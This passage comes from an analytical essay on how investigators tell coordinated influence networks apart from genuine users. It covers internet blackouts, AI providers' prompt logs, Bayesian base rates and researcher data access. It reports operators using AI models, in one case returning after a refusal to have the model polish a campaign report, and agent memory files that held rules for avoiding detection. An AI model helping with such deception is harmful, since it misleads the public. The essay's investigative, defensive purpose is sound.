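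The first of these corrected estimates is evidence against the regression, because its interval lies entirely below 0.147. The second is compatible with no effect, the regression's estimate and much larger effects. In simulations, the method removed nearly all the bias in networks of 4,000 people, but in networks of 500 the typical error from chance alone was 63 to 123 percent of the true effect.

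Using earlier grades as a control also requires that students' grades don't affect their friends' grades in the same term. Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen warn that the equivalent assumption is less credible for outcomes like the number of political tweets in a year, because people respond to one another's tweets within the year. Measuring over shorter periods helps, but friends online can answer each other within seconds.

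A successful correction would also remove an operator's effect, just as adjusting for past sharing would, so an estimate of zero would not show that the accounts were uncoordinated. To distinguish fifty possible operators, each control would need to take at least fifty values.

### When Iran went offline

An event that stops an operator without affecting anyone else would be a more direct test of whether someone is directing the accounts. Iran's internet shutdowns came close to this. In September 2024, Clemson University researchers attributed more than 80 X accounts to Iran's Revolutionary Guards or someone working for them. By one measure, the accounts had produced at least 4 percent of the discussion of Scottish independence on X in early 2024.

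Iran's internet connections collapsed in June 2025 after Israeli and American strikes. UK Defence Journal followed a group of supposedly Scottish pro-independence accounts and found that all of them stopped posting during the blackout and resumed only when it ended. Iran cut itself off again from 8 to 18 January 2026 (*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, 2026). UK Defence Journal reported that several accounts with Scottish personas went quiet within hours.

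An internet blackout in Iran doesn't affect support for Scottish independence, Scottish news or copying among Scots. If accounts promoting independence go silent when the blackout begins and resume when it ends, that is strong evidence that their operators are in Iran. X's own data later supported this inference, showing that the accounts in the June group connected through Iran's app store.

The evidence would be stronger if the list of accounts had been fixed beforehand, because accounts selected for falling silent in June will all show that silence. The January blackout avoids this problem for accounts already under suspicion. A comparison with real Scottish accounts would also show how often busy users stop posting for ten days anyway.

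A shared location does not prove that accounts share a director. If unconnected Iranians had each decided to pose as a Scot, the blackout would have silenced them together too. The real reason to believe in a director here is that such a coincidence is far-fetched. If three hundred Iranians were posting about football, an outage would show only that they were in Iran. The New Arab's *UK says pro-indy Scotland X accounts went silent as Iran cut net* (2026) also stresses that Scotland's independence movement is genuine and has no connection to the Iranian government.

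The same test could have failed a month later. War began on 28 February 2026, and Iran's connectivity fell to about 4 percent of normal. Yet The Jerusalem Post reports that accounts of this kind began posting Iranian propaganda within about a day. Factnameh explains in *How Whitelisted Accounts Shape the Narrative During Iran’s Internet Blackout* that authorities had kept the global internet open to approved users. An analyst who looked only for accounts going silent would have wrongly cleared these.

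*From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026) describes accounts that claimed to be in Scotland, England and Ireland, among other places. According to Euronews (2026), they had posted about domestic grievances for years before turning to Iran. This change of subject is evidence of coordination, but real users also discuss a war when it is in the news, and some real Scots will have taken Iran's side. The real Scottish and Irish people who had been interacting with the accounts would make a natural control group. If few of them changed subject so completely, a common instruction would be the better explanation.

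### The strikes that silenced nobody

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex. A story spread that the strikes had knocked out Russia's propaganda bots, and President Volodymyr Zelensky repeated it. A chart from the internet company Cloudflare showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling almost to zero, which appeared to confirm the story.

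Facciani (2026) explains in *The Russian Bots Didn't Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?* that the bots in the chart were mostly web crawlers, programs that index websites for search engines. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examined the claims about accounts backing Germany's AfD, the American MAGA movement and Reform UK, and found no notable decline.

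This is a failure of relevance, because nobody had shown that the troll accounts ran on Yandex's servers. Even a real lull in hostile posts would therefore have been hard to interpret. The absence of a lull shows only that whoever runs the accounts didn't need those data centres, not that the accounts are independent. DiResta (2026) adds in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that shrinking access to platform data makes such claims harder to check.

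### Other events that could serve as tests

The events below could be used in the same way. Investigators sometimes observe the operator's removal after an arrest, but nobody is known to have tried the others on a suspected network.

| Event | What common direction predicts | What shared taste predicts | What would spoil the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform goes down for everyone | Accounts return in a batch | Owners return at scattered times | Software that reconnects by itself, or a deliberate stagger |
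| A company withdraws an AI model | Accounts switch to the same replacement together | Users switch at different times and to different models | A service that moves all its customers at once |
| The platform starts charging per account | Many accounts lapse together, the least useful first | Each owner decides, and the keenest pay | A generous budget, or a boycott by real users |
| Police arrest the operator | Accounts stop, or stop reacting to new events | Accounts carry on | Colleagues, scheduled posts or AI agents that continue alone |
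| A power cut hits the town where the accounts claim to live | No change in impostors' posting | Some real residents go quiet | Mobile connections, or very few accounts |

A platform outage is the weakest of these because it affects every account alike, so researchers can study only the order in which accounts return. That order can easily mislead, as Moltbook's shutdown in early 2026 showed.

As natural experiments on AI-run accounts, model outages and version changes mainly reveal which accounts use the model. If fifty accounts fall silent during a ChatGPT outage, or change their style on the day of an update, they probably use the same model, but so do millions of unconnected people. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes the gaps that open up in knowledge workers' routines when a language model is taken away. The comparison group therefore has to be independent users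 of the same model. The accounts' later behavior is more informative, because a single operator would make one decision about a replacement for all fifty accounts, whereas separate owners would each decide for themselves.

An arrest is more informative about accounts run by hired staff than about those run by AI agents, which may keep posting for weeks with nobody in charge. In that case, an investigator could look for accounts that ignore a major event in the country they claim to be from, or that repeat the old campaign after it has lost its purpose. As with suspensions, news of an arrest may also frighten unpaid sympathisers into silence.

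Negative controls, such as false dates, could make any of these tests more convincing. An investigator would fix the list of accounts before the event, measure how far their posting fell during it, and repeat the measurement for 100 periods of the same length without such an event. If three of those periods show a fall at least as large, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04.

Another negative control is to check whether the accounts also move together on subjects in which the suspected director has no interest. If they match on the election but not on football, cooking or the weather, that is weak evidence of a campaign by itself, because fans of a party would often do the same. If they match just as closely on everything, the investigator should suspect a shared model, a shared feed or a shared time zone before suspecting a campaign.

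## What evidence beyond behaviour can support a claim of coordination?

A blackout or an arrest reveals an operator only through the accounts' later behaviour. Some companies have more direct evidence. A platform can see which accounts log in from the same phone, a bank can see who pays for them, and an AI provider can read the prompts used to generate their posts.

Records like these can distinguish between explanations that fit the same public data. For example, a message from the operator would show that the hidden common cause of the posts was an order and not a news story. But few records are as clear as a written order, and each kind can mislead.

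| Record | What it supports | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shared logins or devices | One person has access to several accounts | Flatmates, or an agency that manages many clients |
| Payments | Somebody funds the accounts | Open sponsorship of people who already agree |
| Prompts to an AI model | Who asked for a text, and often why | Someone else may have posted it, or nobody |
| Leaked operator documents | A plan, staff and targets | Forgery, or boasting to customers and superiors |
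| A model's error message in a post | A model wrote the text | People who quote such messages as a joke |

Error messages are the easiest of these for outsiders to find. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer discovered the fox8 botnet by searching Twitter for ChatGPT refusals that accounts had posted by mistake. Such a post is good evidence of AI use, but not by itself of coordination, because someone running a single account can make the same mistake.

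Platforms also publish a few records of who controls an account or page. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes Facebook Pages that posed as African news outlets, and reports that some of these Pages publicly listed managers in Russia and Ukraine under Facebook's transparency settings.

Leaked documents usually need a second source. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a brochure from the surveillance company S2T that reporters had found in files leaked from the Colombian military. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that someone later used its model, Claude, to build a platform that closely matched the brochure and to create more than 255 fake social media personas. The match supports the brochure's account of what S2T could do. Anthropic found no evidence that the later stages, such as hacking people's devices,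 had reached real targets.

### Seventy newsrooms with one operator

On 11 September 2025, a set of news websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Anthropic reasonably suspected coordination, but local papers that subscribe to the same news agency also run the same story at the same time.

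The hosting was much better evidence. About 70 sites that looked like independent local newsrooms ran on shared infrastructure behind a single deployment. Anthropic traced the deployment to one operator account and then to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Anthropic could also read the prompts, which included requests for Claude to rewrite one story with opposite political slants for different audiences. A shared conviction would not explain those requests.

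Outsiders can check part of this evidence, though not the prompts, which remain private. Anthropic published the identifier shared across the sites' deployment, along with a sample of the sites and their paired X accounts. Outsiders can also check the bylines, and Anthropic found that the journalists named in them did not exist.

The case is weaker for the more than 250 X accounts that commented on the articles. Anthropic's published evidence for those is mostly the kind that detectors use. Many of the accounts had AI-generated profile photos, and most were created in June and July 2025, when the websites also appeared. Anthropic also could not confirm who had paid for the articles, although the sites' shifting politics suggested several customers.

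### A hashtag in a status report

In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The model refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign. OpenAI therefore had evidence of a plan before it had identified any of the accounts carrying it out.

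The status report listed hashtags that the operation had launched, including an unusual Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for the phrase and found small numbers of posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, beginning in late October, with memes that matched themes in the plan. Many of the accounts were new. Outsiders can repeat the search, but they have to rely on OpenAI's account of the status report.

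OpenAI said it could neither prove nor disprove all of the user's claims, some of which only the platforms could check. Someone writing a report for superiors also has a reason to exaggerate.

The posts did not appear to come from ChatGPT. If the user had polished the status report elsewhere, OpenAI would still have had the plan its model refused to help with, but not the hashtags that led it to the posts. The user also described teams running open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, where no provider keeps logs.

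### When the logs stop short of a director

Prompts can show that several posts have a common source, but not who controls the accounts that posted them. OpenAI found that a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, had generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and that six different X accounts had posted six of them. One of those accounts had over 600,000 followers and another had 827. OpenAI could not confirm how the tweets got from ChatGPT to the accounts, which also seem to have posted other material. One person might run all six accounts, or separate owners might have taken the text from a shared list.

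Anthropic had a similar problem with a network that it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its internal investigations found users who shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination, but who worked through one AI agent platform. The platform's memory files held lists of banned words, approved sources and rules for avoiding detection. The same playbook appeared in every workspace, and the notes mentioned a committee that approved content.

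Anthropic judged central tasking likely but could not verify how much central control there was. Outsiders can look up the network's accounts and websites that Anthropic listed and see some of its habits, such as replacing the protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". They can't see the memory files, which matter because people who follow the same file are following a shared plan even if they have never heard of each other.

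An accuser may also have a stake in the accusation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China. One produced posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI depends on data centres, but it had good evidence here because the users had uploaded work reports about building credible personas and avoiding detection.

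OpenAI also tied the second group to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from ChatGPT. OpenAI based the link on reposts, on accounts from both groups quoting the same tweet within hours, and on signs that the accounts were fake. The link is plausible, particularly since X seems to have acted on its own initiative in suspending the accounts that quoted the tweet, but the evidence is behavioural and comes from the company under attack. OpenAI was more cautious about images that both the second group and an older Chinese operation had used, and called the overlap insufficient to establish a connection.

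### A ladder of claims

Investigators could avoid much confusion by stating which of the following claims they are making.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are alike | Counts of shared posts, links or times | One striking example |
| They are more alike than a null model allows | A null model that keeps ordinary habits and popular items, or well-chosen control accounts | A high similarity score |
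| They influence each other | An experiment, a credible instrument or a replay of the agents | One account regularly posting after another |
| They are under common direction | A record of control, or an event that affects only the operator | Similarity, however extreme |
| AI runs them | A provider's logs, or several kinds of technical evidence | Polished or repetitive writing |
| They are deceptive | Proof that they mislead people about who they are or what they are doing | Anonymity, or the use of AI |

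The order is only rough, because a claim can be true even when the ones above it are false. For example, a careful operator can direct accounts that don't look alike.

Outsiders can sometimes prove deception without any logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how ChatGPT users in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to experts on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Anyone with a search engine can do the same. But OpenAI could not determine how the users in Russia were related to a handful of real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute, so the evidence of deception is stronger than the evidence about who was in charge.

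### How much a flag is worth

Suppose that 1 percent of the groups a detector examines are coordinated, and that it flags 90 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest. The probability that a flagged group is coordinated is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.90}{0.01\times0.90+0.99\times0.02}\approx0.31.$$

Out of 10,000 groups, the detector flags 90 of the 100 coordinated ones and 198 of the 9,900 others. Most flagged groups are uncoordinated because uncoordinated groups far outnumber coordinated ones.

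Now suppose the platform checks login records and finds that 60 percent of coordinated groups share devices, compared with 3 percent of the others. Shared devices are 20 times as likely in coordinated groups, so finding them in a flagged group raises the odds of coordination from 90:198 to 1,800:198, a probability of about 90 percent. If the check finds no shared devices, the probability falls to about 16 percent rather than zero, because some operators use separate devices.

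The calculation requires the new evidence to be independent of the flag, conditional on whether the group is coordinated. A second behavioural detector would usually not meet this requirement, since it will probably flag the same fan clubs as the first. Suppose that, among the groups the first detector flagged, the second also flags 95 percent of the coordinated ones and 80 percent of the innocent ones. Agreement between the two then raises the probability of coordination only from 31 to 35 percent.

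The result also depends on the assumed 1 percent share of groups that are coordinated, and nobody knows the true share. If only one group in 1,000 is coordinated, a flagged group has about a 4 percent probability of being coordinated, and the login evidence raises that to 47 percent. Investigators who start from a tip can start from a higher probability, as OpenAI could when Meta alerted it to the operation behind the African Pages. But they can't then also count the tip as independent confirmation.

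### Acting on a suspicion

A platform that suspended all 288 flagged groups would silence 198 innocent ones, and the fans and activists among them might have trouble proving that nobody directs them. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may also falsely call others bots to discredit them.

The ChatGPT user with the status reports described a similar case, in which operators had supposedly provoked the Chinese dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then reported Hui's replies thousands of times. OpenAI could not confirm that the operators had sent these reports, but X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025. The user also mentioned forged US court documents, meant to persuade a platform to take something down. Such tactics are more effective when a platform acts quickly on accusations.

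Waiting for proof has a cost too, since a campaign may finish its work before an investigation ends. One way to weigh the two is to let B be the benefit of acting against a coordinated group, H the harm of acting against an innocent one, and p the probability that the group is coordinated. Acting is worthwhile if

$$\frac{H}{B}<\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The harm must be less than about 0.45 times the benefit at 31 percent, but can be up to nine times the benefit at 90 percent. Suspending a real protest group a week before an election probably exceeds the 31 percent limit, while leaving its posts out of recommendations for a few days might not.

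Schroeder and colleagues suggest several lighter measures. Platforms could give users an optional tool that labels posts likely to come from a swarm and lets them hide or down-rank those posts. They could discount artificial engagement when ranking posts and sharing revenue. They could also ask accounts to verify themselves periodically while still letting them post anonymously, which would be a small burden for one person but a much larger one for an operator with 300 accounts.

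Lighter measures also have problems. A public label can amount to an accusation, and the owner of an account that a platform quietly down-ranks may never know to appeal. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and to provide a way to correct mistakes. They also note that verification can endanger dissidents if it requires real names, and that millions of people online have no identity documents.

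### Who can get the data

Outside researchers have less access to platform data than they did a few years ago. X ended free academic access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

The European Union's Digital Services Act is the main attempt to reverse this. Its Article 40 covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can apply directly to the company for publicly accessible data, such as public posts, under Article 40(12). They can also request non-public data, which could in principle include login and device records, under Article 40(4), but they need approval from a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator.

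Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* sets out the conditions for the second route. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, decides most cases because most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that the data are necessary and proportionate, and that the research concerns systemic risks in the EU. Harm to elections from influence operations should qualify as a systemic risk, but requesting the login histories of thousands of people, most of them innocent, may not seem proportionate.

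The route to private data opened in late October 2025 and has been slow. *If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) is a team's account of applying for TikTok data on the first day and learning in February that the application had failed on five of the seven criteria. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 and that none of them had yet obtained data. Regulators had still approved no applications by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

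Access to public data is also in dispute. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were not giving researchers adequate access to it. Slaughter and May's *TikTok and Meta found to have breached DSA* notes that a final decision against them could bring fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

Researchers may eventually get access to prompt logs. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under these rules, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). No one has yet tested whether a regulator would let researchers see the prompts of suspected operators. Researchers must also apply separately for each platform, so studying a campaign that wrote its posts with ChatGPT and published them on X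 and Facebook would take three applications.
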